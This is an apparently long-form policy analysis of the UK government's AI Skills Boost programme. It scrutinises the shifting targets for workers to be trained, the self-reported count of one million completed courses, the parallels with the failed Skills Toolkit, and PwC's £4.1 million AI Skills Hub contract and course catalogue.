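Accenture, Salesforce and PwC still gave the target as 7.5 million on the day Kendall raised it to 10 million. PwC put the old figure at the top of the release announcing its own appointment as delivery partner (PwC UK, 2026), and Accenture's UK head, Matt Prebble, spoke of reaching 7.5 million "over the next 3 years", or by early 2029. The companies most likely wrote their statements before anyone told them about the change. If so, DSIT probably did not arrive at 10 million by asking its largest suppliers how many more people they could train.

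### A fifth or a third of the workforce

In June 2025 the government described 7.5 million workers as around 20% of the workforce, and in January 2026 it described 10 million as "nearly a third". These shares are inconsistent, because the first implies a workforce of about 37.5 million and the second implies about 30 million. techUK repeated both in one article and rounded the January share up to a third.

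The government did not explain how it calculated either share, but there are three possible totals in official statistics. The ONS counted 36.7 million jobs in June 2026 and 30.2 million employees on payrolls in August. *UK Employment Rises More Than Expected* (Dichosa, 2026) reported that 34.3 million people were in work in the three months to November 2025, the latest figure available when Kendall spoke.

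| What counts as the workforce | Total | 7.5 million as a share | 10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 36.7 million | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| People in work | 34.3 million | 21.9% | 29.2% |
| Employees on payrolls | 30.2 million | 24.8% | 33.1% |

The number of people in work is the best of the three measures for this purpose. The jobs total counts people with two jobs twice, and about 1.3 million people have a second job. The payroll total excludes the self-employed, whom the programme is meant to help. The figure for people in work is a year old, but the employment rate for people aged 16 to 64 was 75.1% both then and in mid-2026, so a newer figure is unlikely to change the result much.

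On that basis the target rose from 22% of workers to 29%. "Around 20%" was slightly too low, and "nearly a third" is on the high side. Each is defensible alone, but a reader who compares the two would think the target had grown by about two thirds, when it grew by one third.

In her speech of 8 June 2026, Kendall kept the larger share, almost a third of the workforce, but spoke of training 10 million "people" rather than "workers". Counting people makes the target easier to reach, since the courses are open to every adult. The change may have been a casual choice of words, because other official statements from that month still used "workers".

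### The comparison with the Open University

The UK government called AI Skills Boost the biggest targeted training programme since Harold Wilson started the Open University. In a note to the announcement, it explained the claim by comparing the 10 million workers the programme aims to reach with the about 2 million people who have Open University degrees.

The 2 million figure counts people who have finished their degrees over more than half a century, while the 10 million is a goal for 2030. The degrees also involved far more study. UK universities generally rate an honours degree at 360 credits and a credit at ten hours of work, so 2 million degrees represent roughly 7.2 billion hours. The shortest foundation courses take under 20 minutes. If 10 million people each took a 20-minute course, they would study for about 3.3 million hours in total, less than a two-thousandth as much.

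Some people will train for more than 20 minutes. Enterprise Nation described the new courses as lasting from about 20 minutes to a day, and Kendall said the training already delivered included six-week online courses. But even if all 10 million people spent a seven-hour day on a course, the total would be 70 million hours, about 1% of the Open University figure.

The government's numbers also don't support the word "since". If 10 million people on short courses did outweigh 2 million graduates, the programme would be bigger than the Open University itself. To show that it is the biggest since the Open University, the government would have to compare it with the large schemes in between, such as the drive to improve adult literacy and numeracy that Tony Blair's government began in 2001, and the note doesn't do this. "Targeted" is also a strange word for training open to every adult in the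 country.

Kendall's own version was more careful at first. In her Bloomberg speech, just after announcing money for tech jobs, she said the measures "taken together" would be the biggest single plan to raise the nation's skills since the Open University. A week later, on 4 February, she told the House of Commons the same about the target of 10 million workers, according to Westminster Brief. She repeated the claim in June, this time describing the plan as the biggest national training effort since the Open University.

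She may be right on headcount alone, since few British training schemes have tried to reach 10 million people. Lord Evans had urged ministers in November 2025 to model a national AI programme on the Open University. Ministers then used the comparison but left out the features that made the university expensive and valuable, such as tutors, years of study and assessed work.

### What the £27 million for TechLocal buys

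In the announcement, the government gave a jobs figure for only one new spending amount, the £27 million for TechLocal, the local strand of TechFirst, up from £18 million in June 2025. It did not say where the extra £9 million came from, and it still gave TechFirst's total as £187 million. If the other three strands had kept their original funding, the total would be about £196 million, so the government must have either cut another strand or not updated the total.

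TechLocal's purpose changed along with its budget. The government dropped the June plan's seed money for technology products. It now wanted to help employers fill or create up to 1,000 tech jobs and to pay for new degrees and traineeships in AI. Kendall said the scheme was for women in particular.

Innovate UK ran two competitions for the money, both open from 4 February to 18 March 2026. One funds projects that connect local people with tech jobs, with grants of £100,000 to £225,000 from a fund of up to £7.6 million. The jobs must be entry-level, offer at least 25 hours a week and last at least six months, according to the government's *TechFirst Local*, a guidance page that uses the scheme's new name. Projects could begin in July 2026 and must end by March 2027. techUK said that assessors would look at how many jobs a project would create, how good they were and how many women it would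 help into work. Businesses, charities and universities can lead a project but councils cannot, according to Innovate UK's *Applicant Briefing TechLocal Connecting Local Talent to Local Tech Jobs* (2026). Not letting councils lead seems a missed opportunity, since the government had just recruited their association to AI Skills Boost.

The other competition pays for new courses, graduate traineeships and work experience in AI. The courses are at bachelor's or master's level, and the projects can run until March 2030, according to Innovate UK's *Applicant Briefing MFA 2375 TechLocal AI Professional Degree and Traineeship Accelerator* (2026). Grants range from £100,000 to £300,000, from a fund of up to £7.8 million. The East Midlands Growth Hub's *TechLocal Grant Competition*, a notice for local applicants, lists support for women, regional impact and partnerships with employers as priorities.

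The two funds total £15.4 million. The government had said that organisations could bid for the £27 million through these two competitions, but the guidance does not account for the other £11.6 million, which may be for later rounds or running costs. The jobs target also changed, from "up to" 1,000 in January to "at least" 1,000 in the guidance.

If the jobs competition places exactly 1,000 people and spends its whole fund, it will cost £7,600 per person. That is far more than the government pays for a worker on an AI Skills Boost course, which the companies provide free. But an outsider can check whether the money led to a job of the stated length and hours. The scheme is also tiny beside the programme the government announced with it, since 1,000 people are 0.01% of that programme's 10 million.

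### Eight more partners in June 2026

Kendall announced eight more partners on 8 June 2026, at a London summit on AI adoption. Kendall (2026) said in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* that they came from priority sectors such as manufacturing and the creative industries. The government did not list them in its release that day. Announcements by the partners identify six: Adobe, Enterprise Nation, Pearson, the Chartered Management Institute (CMI), the accountants' body ICAEW and Make UK, which represents manufacturers.

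Like the January group, they include more organisations that can reach workers than companies that make courses. Enterprise Nation has a community of 180,000 small business owners and said it would join working groups on SME training, incentives, badges and evaluation. CMI (2026), which has more than 230,000 members, said DSIT had asked it to support the rollout. ICAEW might prove one of the more useful additions, since small business owners often ask their accountants about technology. It said the programme would focus during 2026 on foundation training, SMEs and the public sector, and that partners such as ICAEW would run events and guided training alongside the online courses.

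Adobe promised to put courses from its Digital Academy on the AI Skills Hub for free. The academy's courses were already available on YouTube, IBM's SkillsBuild and elsewhere, so Adobe, like several founding partners, was offering existing material.

The education company Pearson said its experience in testing and certifying skills would help the programme move from "training participation to verified workforce readiness" (Pearson, 2026). Pearson sells tests and certificates, so it has an interest in saying so, but it is right that people can take a course without gaining the skill. Pearson did not say when such testing would begin or who would pay for it.

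None of these six said how many workers it would train. The government kept the target at 10 million, although in January it had treated new partners as a reason to raise it. Keeping it there was sensible, because the partnership had by then reported 1.7 million completed courses but not how many people had completed them. Some January partners were still deciding what they would do. On 8 June, more than four months after joining, Cisco signed a memorandum of understanding with DSIT in which it agreed to explore ways to support AI Skills Boost further.

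## The company reports behind the million completed courses

In January 2026, the government's main measure of progress was the number of completed courses, which stood at 1,001,147. Eleven companies each calculated a total for their own AI training and sent it to DSIT, which published the sum. The UK government said in its explainer of 28 January that the companies had shared their data that month and that the figure covered every AI course they had delivered since June 2025.

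The courses range from introductory lessons to training in data science and machine learning engineering, and each completion counts as one, whatever the course's length. The learners include the companies' own employees as well as their customers, clients and platform users. The total could include a BT manager on an internal course, a bookkeeper learning the AI features in Sage's software and a student using IBM's SkillsBuild.

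DSIT did not publish a definition of a course or a completion, so the companies presumably used their own. The definition can change the total a great deal. A four-hour course produces one completion per learner, but the same material split into twelve 20-minute modules could produce twelve. The government said the partners had used workshops as well as online courses. A face-to-face workshop may have no quiz or last page, so someone has to decide whether attending counts as completing it.

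A note to the UK government's *Free AI training for all, as government and industry programme expands* attributes the million to "self-reported calculations" by the eleven companies. Each company may simply have added up its records, or some may have made estimates, for instance because they run a worldwide training website and had to work out how many learners live in the UK. Either way, the total is given to the last digit, but a sum of eleven numbers calculated in different ways can't be that exact. The total also passed a million by only 1,147 courses, or about 0.1%, so a slightly stricter counting rule would have put it below a million.

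### One Big Thing

The total probably reached a million only because the government included courses from One Big Thing, a yearly training drive for civil servants. The 2025 round was about AI and ran from 13 October 2025 to 13 February 2026, according to the Civil Service's *The theme for One Big Thing 2025 is AI for All* (2025). Organisers asked every civil servant to take a 60-minute online course, or a version made by their own department, and then join local activities.

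DSIT did not say how many of the completions came from One Big Thing, but earlier rounds give a rough idea of its size. In 2023, 212,000 civil servants took part in the round on data. The Cabinet Office counted 161,152 people who completed the online course in the 2024 round, on innovation. Its *OBT2024 Evaluation* gives this as 39.2% of the civil servants in scope, which implies that about 411,000 could have taken the course.

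A partial figure for the AI round is much lower. HMRC, the tax authority, said that 13.2% of its employees had completed part one, according to National Technology News' *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training*. That is about 9,500 of the 72,258 people HMRC employed in December 2025. Part one takes only 15 minutes, according to *Part 1*, the web page for HMRC's digital badge.

If the whole civil service had taken part at HMRC's rate, One Big Thing would have supplied about 54,000 completions, or 5% of the million. If participation had matched the 2023 round, the share would have been 21%. The actual share is probably in between, because HMRC may have been slower than other departments and the round still had weeks to run when the companies sent in their data. HMRC's 9,500 participants alone are eight times the margin by which the total passed a million, provided that DSIT counted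 part one as a course, so without One Big Thing the announced total would almost certainly have been below a million.

It is also unclear how these courses came to be counted in a total that the government attributed to eleven companies. The Cabinet Office developed part one, according to HMRC's page. Some of the companies may have helped to deliver the rest and counted it as their own, or DSIT may have added a government figure to the companies' figures. The government's two explanations on 28 January do not settle this.

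One Big Thing is in one respect the best part of the count, because everyone who took it was a worker and nearly all of them presumably work in the UK. But it is almost worthless as evidence of what the partnership achieved, because civil servants would have received this training even if the eleven companies had never signed up. The scheme had run every autumn since 2023. Markson (2025) reported in *All civil servants to get AI training* that the Cabinet Office had chosen AI as the 2025 subject by 9 June, the day Starmer announced the partnership.

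### How ministers described the total

The government described the same million in several ways over the following months, and some of the differences matter.

| Date | Source | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | UK government, press release | "one million courses since June" |
| 28 January 2026 | UK government, note to the press release | Training "delivered in the UK since 2025" |
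| 28 January 2026 | UK government, explainer | "all AI skills courses delivered by partners since June 2025" |
| January 2026 | UK government, progress report on the Action Plan | "over 1 million free AI courses to workers across the UK" |
| 20 April 2026 | Parallel Parliament, Narayan's answer | "more than 1 million free AI training courses to workers across the UK" |
| 5 June 2026 | Parallel Parliament, Narayan's answer | "over 1 million courses between June 2025 and January 2026" |

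Taken literally, the note's phrase "since 2025" includes the five months before the partnership existed. The companies would then have recorded about 77,000 completions a month over 13 months, instead of about 130,000 a month since the launch. June is more likely to be right, because the explainer is the fuller account and Narayan gave Parliament the same dates. The note may just be carelessly worded. However, it is the only one of the three January 28 descriptions that limits the training to the UK, so a reader has to rely on it for that limit even though its dates are probably wrong.

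The words "free" and "to workers" first appeared in the progress report, and the explainer supports neither. Under the explainer's definition, the total includes all the partners' AI courses, and customers who buy business software may well pay for training in how to use it. Platform users don't need to have a job either. Salesforce's UK head said in the January announcement that its free training was for everyone, "from learners to workers". Most of the courses may have been free and most of the learners workers, but DSIT published no figures for either. Narayan still told Parliament in April that all the courses were free and for workers.

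Starmer's foreword to the progress report could also mislead readers, in a different way, because it measured progress towards a target for workers by counting courses. He wrote that the government had worked with industry to deliver over a million courses "towards our goal of upskilling 10 million workers". The programme was about a tenth of the way there only if every completion belonged to a different worker. If the average worker had finished two courses, it was about a twentieth of the way.

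### People, workers and extra training

At HMRC, one person could easily count twice in the total. By December 2025, HMRC had trained 25,549 employees to use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, while One Big Thing was running. If Microsoft delivered the Copilot training and reported it to DSIT, an official who completed both that training and One Big Thing would add two completions to the million.

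Counting people exactly would be difficult, because DSIT would have to match names or email addresses across eleven companies, and many learners would reasonably object to that. Estimating a range would be much easier. Each company could report how many different people it had trained, which most training websites can work out from their user accounts. The number of people trained across the whole partnership would then lie between the largest of those eleven figures and their sum, though that range might be wide.

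The total also includes an unknown number of students, jobseekers and retired people, who don't count towards a target for workers. It isn't broken down by size of employer, so it can't be used to measure progress towards the 2 million workers who are supposed to come from SMEs.

Many of the learners probably had AI skills already. Few people begin with machine learning engineering, so those who completed an advanced course had most likely studied or worked with AI before. Training them further may be very useful to their employers, but much of the programme's purpose was to bring AI to workers who had never used it, and these courses don't do that.

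The million also includes training that would have happened anyway, which outsiders cannot separate out because DSIT published no baseline. Judging by Microsoft's own numbers, a good deal of the total was probably already planned. If the company had trained its 1.5 million people in the UK at an even pace since late 2023, when it pledged to train a million, it would have trained more than 400,000 of them between the launch and late January. This estimate is crude and counts people instead of courses, but it equals about two fifths of the partnership's total.

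Even if the average learner finished three courses, the partners reached about 330,000 people in under eight months, which is a lot of people to have learned something about AI. But the million is a count of completed courses, so it can't be compared directly with a target of 10 million workers.

### Commercial sensitivity

The government said it could not share a breakdown by company or by course because of "commercial sensitivity". This concern has some merit, because Google and Microsoft compete for business customers, and a rival could learn from the figures which company's training was popular and which was failing. Companies that give DSIT their data voluntarily could also stop doing so if it published more than they wanted.

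But the objection applies to figures that identify a company, and most useful breakdowns wouldn't identify one. DSIT could combine the eleven companies' figures and publish how many completions were introductory and how many advanced, or how many came from the partners' own staff. It could also publish a separate figure for One Big Thing, which is a government scheme with no competitors. The government gave no reason for leaving out these breakdowns. It may not have had them, if each company sent only one total.

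The government has published figures of this kind before. In early 2021 it released registrations and completions for individual courses on the Skills Toolkit, a government website that linked to free online courses, many from commercial providers. According to those figures, 9,975 people had registered for an introduction to financial management from Corndel, a training company, and 178 had completed it. Cisco, now a partner in AI Skills Boost, supplied the third most popular course.

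### The Skills Toolkit

The Department for Education launched the Toolkit in April 2020, early in the first Covid lockdown, to help people improve their digital and number skills. As with AI Skills Boost, the courses came from outside providers, including Amazon and Microsoft, and the department relied on those providers to say how many people took them. The department spent more than £1 million building and advertising the site.

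The department first claimed that 136,000 people had started courses in the opening month, but had to withdraw the figure. Its later estimate for the first eight months, given in Parallel Parliament's *Skills Toolkit* (2021), was about the same, at 138,000 by 27 December 2020. That estimate counted "course registrations" rather than "people", a distinction that ministers have blurred with AI Skills Boost.

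Much of the overcounting came from web traffic. In late 2020, Camden, a reporter for the further education newspaper FE Week, found that people could use 39 of the 79 courses without registering (*‘Deeply concerning’: Minister’s ‘Skills Toolkit’ figures prove inaccurate, DfE admits*). Three providers told him they tracked visitors through unique web addresses and passed the numbers to the department as "starts". Someone who clicked on a link and left could therefore be counted as having begun a course.

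The skills minister, Gillian Keegan, used these numbers in Parliament, telling an MP that there had been 97,615 course starts by 30 September 2020. Two weeks later she said there had been 118,011 by 4 October. When FE Week asked whether 20,000 people had started courses in four days, the department could not confirm it and said it had found problems with the data for several courses.

Completions, which AI Skills Boost now uses, turned out to be unreliable as well. The providers had very different rules for what counted as one, according to Camden, in *Revealed*:

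- **Corndel** recorded a completion when someone spent at least three minutes on one component of a course.
- **Good Things Foundation**, a digital inclusion charity, recorded one when a learner reached the end of a resource and clicked a button to move on.
- **Learning Curve Group** required learners to submit assessments and score at least 75%.
- **FutureLearn** required them to mark over 90% of the steps as done, attempt every test question and score over 70%.

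The department added all of these together, for a total of 30,254 completions by 24 January 2021. Nobody could tell from that total how many people had passed a test and how many had looked at a page for three minutes. In March the department added a warning to its data that a completion "may simply represent that a user has accessed learning material", Camden reported in *DfE admits official Skills Toolkit completion data may just be starts*. It also admitted that providers did not tell it which country learners were in, though it expected most to be in the UK.

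Earlier that month, the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees how government bodies use statistics, had written to the department's chief statistician. In the letter, *Use of unpublished data during Parliamentary Questions*, Gregory (2021) objected that ministers had twice given Parliament unpublished Toolkit figures, one set on registrations and the other on completions. She welcomed the decision to put the data into an official statistical release, but asked for clearer notes on its limits, including where the learners were. She wrote that, as a general principle, readers should have enough detail about the method to understand the figures fully.

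The department replied that it had always known the providers counted differently and had labelled the statistics "experimental" for that reason, according to Camden, in *DfE knuckles rapped by stats watchdog over Skills Toolkit data*. This was a fair defence of the published tables but a weaker one of ministers, because Gavin Williamson, the Education Secretary, had already praised the Toolkit's "transformational impact" on furloughed workers.

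The department stopped publishing the data after May 2022, even though the notes had improved. Camden reported in *Skills toolkit platform launched in lockdown is under review* that this was because some providers had not sent in complete returns and the department did not have reliable statistics. The last totals were about 256,200 registrations and 51,700 completions. The platform later closed.

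DSIT reports completed courses for AI Skills Boost, not clicks or registrations, which avoids the Toolkit's worst mistake. This is a real improvement, because the Toolkit had about five registrations for every completion. But there is no sign that DSIT has solved the problem of providers using different rules, and it has published less about those rules than the Department for Education eventually did.

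The difference in scale between the two schemes is another reason to treat the figures with caution. The Toolkit recorded about 2,000 completions a month and AI Skills Boost about 130,000. Interest in AI since ChatGPT appeared probably explains part of the difference, and the rest may come from what the government chose to count. The Toolkit figures covered courses on one government website, while the AI Skills Boost total covers all the AI training that eleven very large companies provide, including training for their own staff.

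### HOLEX's warning

Sue Pember compared the programme with the Toolkit within days of the January announcement. She is policy lead at HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, and was a senior government skills official from 2000 to 2013. She told Patel, in *AI Skills Hub risks ‘copy and paste of past failure’*, that the lesson of the Toolkit was that "take-up and outcomes matter more than headline registration numbers". She called the ambition positive but thought the programme might be more of a rebrand than a real change.

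HOLEX has an interest here because its members teach adults and have to report on every learner in detail. In 2020 Pember had complained that the Toolkit's providers faced much lower standards than HOLEX's members did. Her point about registrations fits the Toolkit better than it fits AI Skills Boost. She is still right about outcomes, because the completion count is the same whether a worker who finishes a course on writing prompts uses AI every day afterwards or never uses it again.

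She had explained in 2020 that colleges collect enrolment data so they can follow a learner through to completion and a qualification, which lets them compare one route with another. DSIT has completion figures, but it has not published what happened to the people who finished the courses or how many started them, which would show how many gave up.

### The government's account of its tracking

Ministers have said very little about how they follow the companies' training. In April 2026, Narayan told an MP that the government was tracking delivery, and pointed to published participation and completion rates for AI-related apprenticeships and Skills Bootcamps. For AI Skills Boost, he gave only the January figure of one million completed courses, which was by then almost three months old. A week earlier, Baroness Lloyd of Effra had given the same figure in the Lords in reply to a question about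 measures of value for money, according to Parallel Parliament.

On 21 May an MP asked for DSIT's tracking methods. Narayan replied on 5 June, four days late, but did not describe any. He repeated the January figure of one million completed courses and said that an update would follow "shortly".

DSIT may not have had much of a method to describe. If the companies emailed figures every few months and an official added them up, DSIT could easily have said so. That can be an honest way to run a voluntary partnership, but MPs would also have learned that no one in government was checking the totals, or at least that no one could say how they were checked.

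### From 1 million to 1.7 million

Three days later, on 8 June 2026, the UK government announced that people had completed more than 1.7 million courses. It gave no exact figure this time, and did not explain how it had calculated the total or say whether the thirteen partners that joined in January had contributed. If Cisco and Multiverse had started reporting their training, the total would have risen even if nobody had taken an extra course. The last weeks of One Big Thing probably added some completions too.

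The date of the 1.7 million figure is also uncertain. Enterprise Nation, which joined the programme that week, wrote that it was the total "as of April 2026". If the companies recorded the additional 700,000 completions between 28 January and 8 June, they averaged about 160,000 a month, a modest rise from the 130,000 a month before January. If they had reached the total by the end of April, the average was about 230,000 a month, a considerable rise.

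The government appears not to have published a newer total. On 8 July the business minister Blair McDougall told MPs about the drive to train 10 million people and what it might be worth to the economy, but gave no count, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The best available measure at the end of the year is therefore a total that may date from April.

### The pace needed to reach 10 million

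Whether 160,000 completions a month is fast enough depends on how many courses each worker takes and on what "by 2030" means. The table shows how many completions a month the partnership would need after 8 June 2026, starting from 1.7 million.

| Courses per worker | Completions needed in all | Monthly pace to the end of 2030 | Monthly pace to the start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 million | about 150,000 | about 190,000 |
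| Two | 20 million | about 330,000 | about 430,000 |
| Three | 30 million | about 520,000 | about 660,000 |

The government has not said whether it means the start or the end of 2030. The start is 43 months from June 2026 and the end is 55, so the earlier deadline requires a pace more than a quarter faster. In December 2025 Kendall spoke of the next five years, which suggests the end of 2030. The promise in the January press release was to reach 10 million workers "this decade", which most people would take to end on 31 December 2029.

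At 160,000 completions a month, the partnership would reach its target only by the later deadline, and only if every completion came from a different worker. At 230,000 a month, it would meet either deadline on the same assumption, but would fall well short if each worker took two courses. Learners who are not workers would make the target harder to reach. If one in five were a student, a jobseeker or retired, the lowest figure in the table would rise from about 150,000 to about 200,000.

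Workers who take part probably complete more than one course on average, and the government seems to want them to. It set up the Hub so that people who finish a foundation course can follow a "tailored learning journey" to further ones. A worker who does that has probably learned more than someone who stops after 20 minutes, but each extra course they finish widens the gap between the completion total and the number of workers the programme has reached.

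## The AI Skills Hub: contract, registrations and outside inspections

The AI Skills Hub is better documented publicly than the companies' own training, because the state bought it by open tender and users have to open an account. UKRI's contract with PwC was worth £4,148,645. The contract predated the 7.5 million target by almost six months, so nobody could have designed the Hub to meet that target.

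### BridgeAI and the tender

UKRI advertised the work on 16 July 2024, 12 days after the general election that brought Labour to power, so officials must have done most of the planning under the Conservatives. EVinfo's *The new UK AI Skills Hub essentially provides links to advertisements* reported that in 2026 the Conservatives called the website "embarrassing" and a waste of taxpayers' money. But Labour was in office when UKRI signed the contract, and Labour ministers chose to direct the whole country to the site.

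The Hub accounted for about 4% of the £100 million BridgeAI scheme. BridgeAI gives businesses and AI developers funding, expert support and ways to share what they learn, according to techUK's *Innovate UK launches new AI Skills Hub*. An advisory group drawn from government departments and state-backed innovation centres oversees it. UKRI wanted the Hub to remove one obstacle to AI adoption, the shortage of data and AI skills in industry, and hoped this would especially help "underperforming sectors".

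Besides the training catalogue, UKRI asked for an analysis of skills gaps and a place where employers could say what training they needed. The supplier also had to keep reviewing the "AI skills for business framework", a national document that the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's institute for data science and AI, would look after once BridgeAI ended. UKRI wanted the Hub to be "self-sustainable", which presumably meant that it would eventually run without government money.

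UKRI set a ceiling of £4,166,667 for 18 months' work, and PwC's price was £18,022 lower, less than half a percent. The redacted contract from UKRI (2025) runs from 16 December 2024 to 31 March 2026, which is fifteen and a half months. PwC therefore received almost the full budget for about six-sevenths of the advertised time. A late start may explain the shorter term, since 31 March is the end of the government's financial year.

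UKRI's award notice also includes an optional extra year for £822,522. This is almost certainly on top of the £4,148,645, because the original tender priced the two separately, though the notice's wording leaves some doubt. All these figures exclude VAT. UKRI had published the contract price, to the pound, in January 2025, but Carmi, Duarte and colleagues (2026) complained in *The Real Cost of the UK’s ‘Free AI Training for All’* that nobody knew precisely what the Hub had cost.

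### The complaint that specialists lost out

Eleven bidders competed for the contract. UKRI gave quality 85% of the marks and price 15%, which helps explain why PwC could bid so close to the ceiling. A scoring formula common in public procurement gives the cheapest bidder full marks for price and a bidder asking twice as much half marks. If UKRI used that formula, a rival bidding half PwC's price would have gained 7.5 marks out of 100 over PwC. PwC could have made that up by scoring about 9% higher on quality.

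Weighting quality this heavily is reasonable when the buyer isn't sure exactly what it needs, and it guards against choosing a cheap supplier that does poor work. It also favours bidders who are good at writing bids, which large consulting firms have a lot of practice doing.

In Computer Weekly's *The UK government's AI skills programme betrays UK workers*, ten academics and campaigners objected to the choice of PwC. They wanted an investigation into why UKRI had passed over "proven" national providers of data, AI and digital skills training that had also tendered. They did not name those providers or say how their bids had scored, and UKRI's award notice names only the winner. PwC beat ten other bidders, but there is no public evidence that any of them had a better plan.

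The rules did not exclude specialists. A contract summary from UKRI (2025) lists the work as suitable for small firms, charities and social enterprises. But it also classifies the work as business and management consultancy, so a stronger complaint is about how UKRI defined the job. UKRI asked for research, a catalogue and engagement with industry, which is the sort of work PwC routinely does. A buyer that wanted to teach nervous beginners might have written a different tender and attracted different bids.

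Carmi and colleagues came closer to this argument when they objected that the money wasn't going to the local and community organisations that have taught digital skills for years. Some of the critics have a stake in the question, including Tania Duarte, who signed both articles and founded We and AI, a non-profit that promotes AI literacy.

### Whether £4.1 million paid for a website

The best-known criticism of the Hub is *The UK paid £4.1 million for a bookmarks site*, which the programmer Kalam published on his blog on 28 January 2026. He pointed out that PwC had not written any of the courses and that the site only linked to other companies' pages. He thought a small British web business could have built something better for less than 5% of the price, or roughly £200,000.

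Kalam was right about the links but wrong about what the money paid for. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords on 13 April 2026 that the contract had received £4 million, according to Parallel Parliament. The money covered the website, the course research, the outreach, gathering feedback, and helping businesses to train staff and adopt AI. By late January PwC had held more than 65 events in cities including Belfast, Bradford, Cardiff and Glasgow, according to PwC UK. It had also consulted over 2,000 employers and learners through interviews, surveys and focus groups.

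Lloyd did not say how much each activity cost, but PwC's prices give a rough idea. Its price for the optional extra year works out at about £69,000 a month, compared with £268,000 a month for the original term. Most of the original money must therefore have paid for one-off work, such as building the site and researching skills gaps, or for outreach that UKRI expected to scale back.

The second price comes from DSIT's *Invitation to Tender* (2026), which offered up to £1.5 million to design, build and host a replacement website and maintain it for about two and a half years. If a more ambitious site costs no more than that, either PwC spent at least £2.6 million on things other than the original website, or UKRI overpaid for it. The comparison is a little unfair to PwC, because the new supplier will start with an existing catalogue and PwC's research.

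The phrase "£4.1 million website" is therefore inaccurate, but that does not show that the contract was good value. Sixty-five events and a round of consultation could be worth a few million pounds if they changed what many businesses did. Without a cost breakdown or attendance figures for the events, nobody outside UKRI and PwC can judge whether they were.

### Registered learners

PwC said in January that "more than 2,000 users have registered and started learning" since June 2025. Read literally, this excludes people who registered but did not start learning, so total registrations may have been somewhat higher. Later figures from ministers count all registered learners, whether or not they started a course. Lloyd gave the March total and Narayan the April one, in an answer published by Parallel Parliament.

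| Date | Registered learners | New learners a day since the previous figure | Contract price per registered learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | just over 2,000 | about 9 | about £2,070 |
| 19 March 2026 | 55,952 | about 1,080 | £74 |
| 24 April 2026 | 65,965 | about 280 | £63 |

Given the January figure, the Hub cannot have been the main source of the million completed courses. To account for all of them, its users would have had to finish about 500 courses each, at a time when the Hub listed about 600. Even at ten courses each, they would have completed only 20,000, or 2% of the total.

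In the 50 days after Kendall's announcement on 28 January, the Hub gained about 27 times as many learners as in its first seven months. Kalam had predicted that almost nobody would use the site, and he was wrong about registrations. But by the five weeks to 24 April, daily registrations had fallen by about three quarters.

At 280 registrations a day, the Hub would have about 540,000 registered learners by the end of 2030, or 5% of the programme's target of 10 million workers. New publicity could increase registrations, and the June 2026 announcements may have done so, but ministers do not seem to have published a later figure. The programme will have to reach most of those workers in other ways, mainly through the partners' own training and employers.

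Registering also doesn't mean that a person has been trained. In March a peer asked how many users had completed a course through the Hub, and what share came from groups that the government considers digitally excluded. Lloyd answered neither question. On 21 April an MP asked how many people had taken courses through the Hub and how many courses they had taken. Narayan replied eight days later that there had not been time to answer before Prorogation, the end of the parliamentary session, according to Parallel Parliament. When asked again in May, he gave the registration figure for 24 April, which officials had probably collected in response to the April question.

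Ministers may not have had the completion figures. Learners finish their courses on the providers' own websites, so unless the providers report back, PwC can see who opened an account and who clicked on a link, but not who completed a course.

### Value for money

The cost per registered learner fell from over £2,000 to £63, almost entirely because the number of registrations rose after a minister gave a speech while the contract price stayed the same. The fall doesn't mean that PwC did anything more cheaply or that the people who registered learned anything.

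The measure also counts the whole contract as spending on the website's users, although some of the money paid for research and for events whose audiences may never have registered. It counts someone who opened an account out of curiosity, perhaps after reading criticism of the site, the same as someone who finished five courses. And it includes people who would have found Amazon's or Microsoft's free courses through a search engine without the Hub.

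A more useful figure would be the cost for each person who learned something they would not otherwise have learned. Lloyd's description of the government's plans goes some way towards this. She said officials would track three kinds of evidence:

- **Delivery:** how much people use the platform and take up training.
- **Outcomes:** surveys asking whether learners have better skills, are more employable and have better access to AI resources.
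- **Economic effects:** costs and time saved, and greater use of AI within organisations.

These measures are sensible, but Lloyd did not mention comparing learners with similar people who had not used the Hub. Without that comparison, a bookkeeper who began using AI this year would count as a success even if her employer had bought the software and trained her itself. The keenest learners also tend to be the ones who answer surveys. On 13 April, two weeks after the contract's original expiry date, Lloyd was still describing the measurement as something to be done in the future.

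The government's existing checks also do not clearly cover the Hub. A week later, according to Parallel Parliament, Narayan gave examples of the AI training that the government funds and evaluates but did not include the Hub, presumably because it lists training rather than providing it.

### What FE Week found in the catalogue

FE Week published the most systematic check of the catalogue in the week of the January announcement. Patel reported that visitors had to create an account before they could see the list of more than 590 courses. The courses ranged from 20-minute modules to university master's degrees, and about 60% charged a fee. Many listings only advertised a course and sent the user to the provider's site.

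Microsoft, Google and Amazon were exceptions, charging for only four of the 137 courses they supplied. That leaves about 450 other courses, of which about 350, or more than three quarters, charged a fee. The three companies also supplied over half of all the free courses, so learners who could not pay were choosing largely from courses by companies that sell AI products.

FE Week counted fewer listings than PwC, which gave a total of "over 660" on the day of the announcement. PwC may have removed some listings that week, or the two may have counted differently. Computer Weekly's figure of 595 supports FE Week's count.

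The government had promised free access only to a short list of foundation courses (14 at the time), so the paid courses did not break its promise. But a beginner who had heard a minister promise free training could easily end up at a paid course. EVinfo, a personal website, described answering the Hub's questions about skills and industry and getting two recommendations, a £750 film-making course and a £590 advertising course. This is one person's experience, and the same article wrongly said that the Hub had nothing like an introduction to AI, since FE Week found Amazon's *Introduction to Generative AI* there. Sue Pember of HOLEX also worried that people would be asked to pay "within a few clicks", and feared the Hub could become a marketing tool for expensive courses.

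PwC said in its June 2025 launch release that the Hub would open new markets for training providers and "create sales channels for AI technology partners". This commercial aim made some sense for a site meant to serve building firms and hauliers, some of which have training budgets, but much less once the government began sending every adult in the country to the same catalogue.

PwC's own research suggests that the catalogue could solve only part of the problem, even for businesses. Only 17.3% of employers in the Hub's four industries said reluctant staff were a barrier to training. Cost and the difficulty of finding the right course were bigger obstacles. A good catalogue makes courses easier to find, but it does little about cost if most of them aren't free.

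### Wrong, old and missing courses

One listing was clearly faulty. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner for creators' rights, noticed that a one-hour course on AI and intellectual property taught "fair use", a doctrine of American copyright law. The UK has a narrower rule called fair dealing. A British business that relied on the course could have copied material it had no right to copy.

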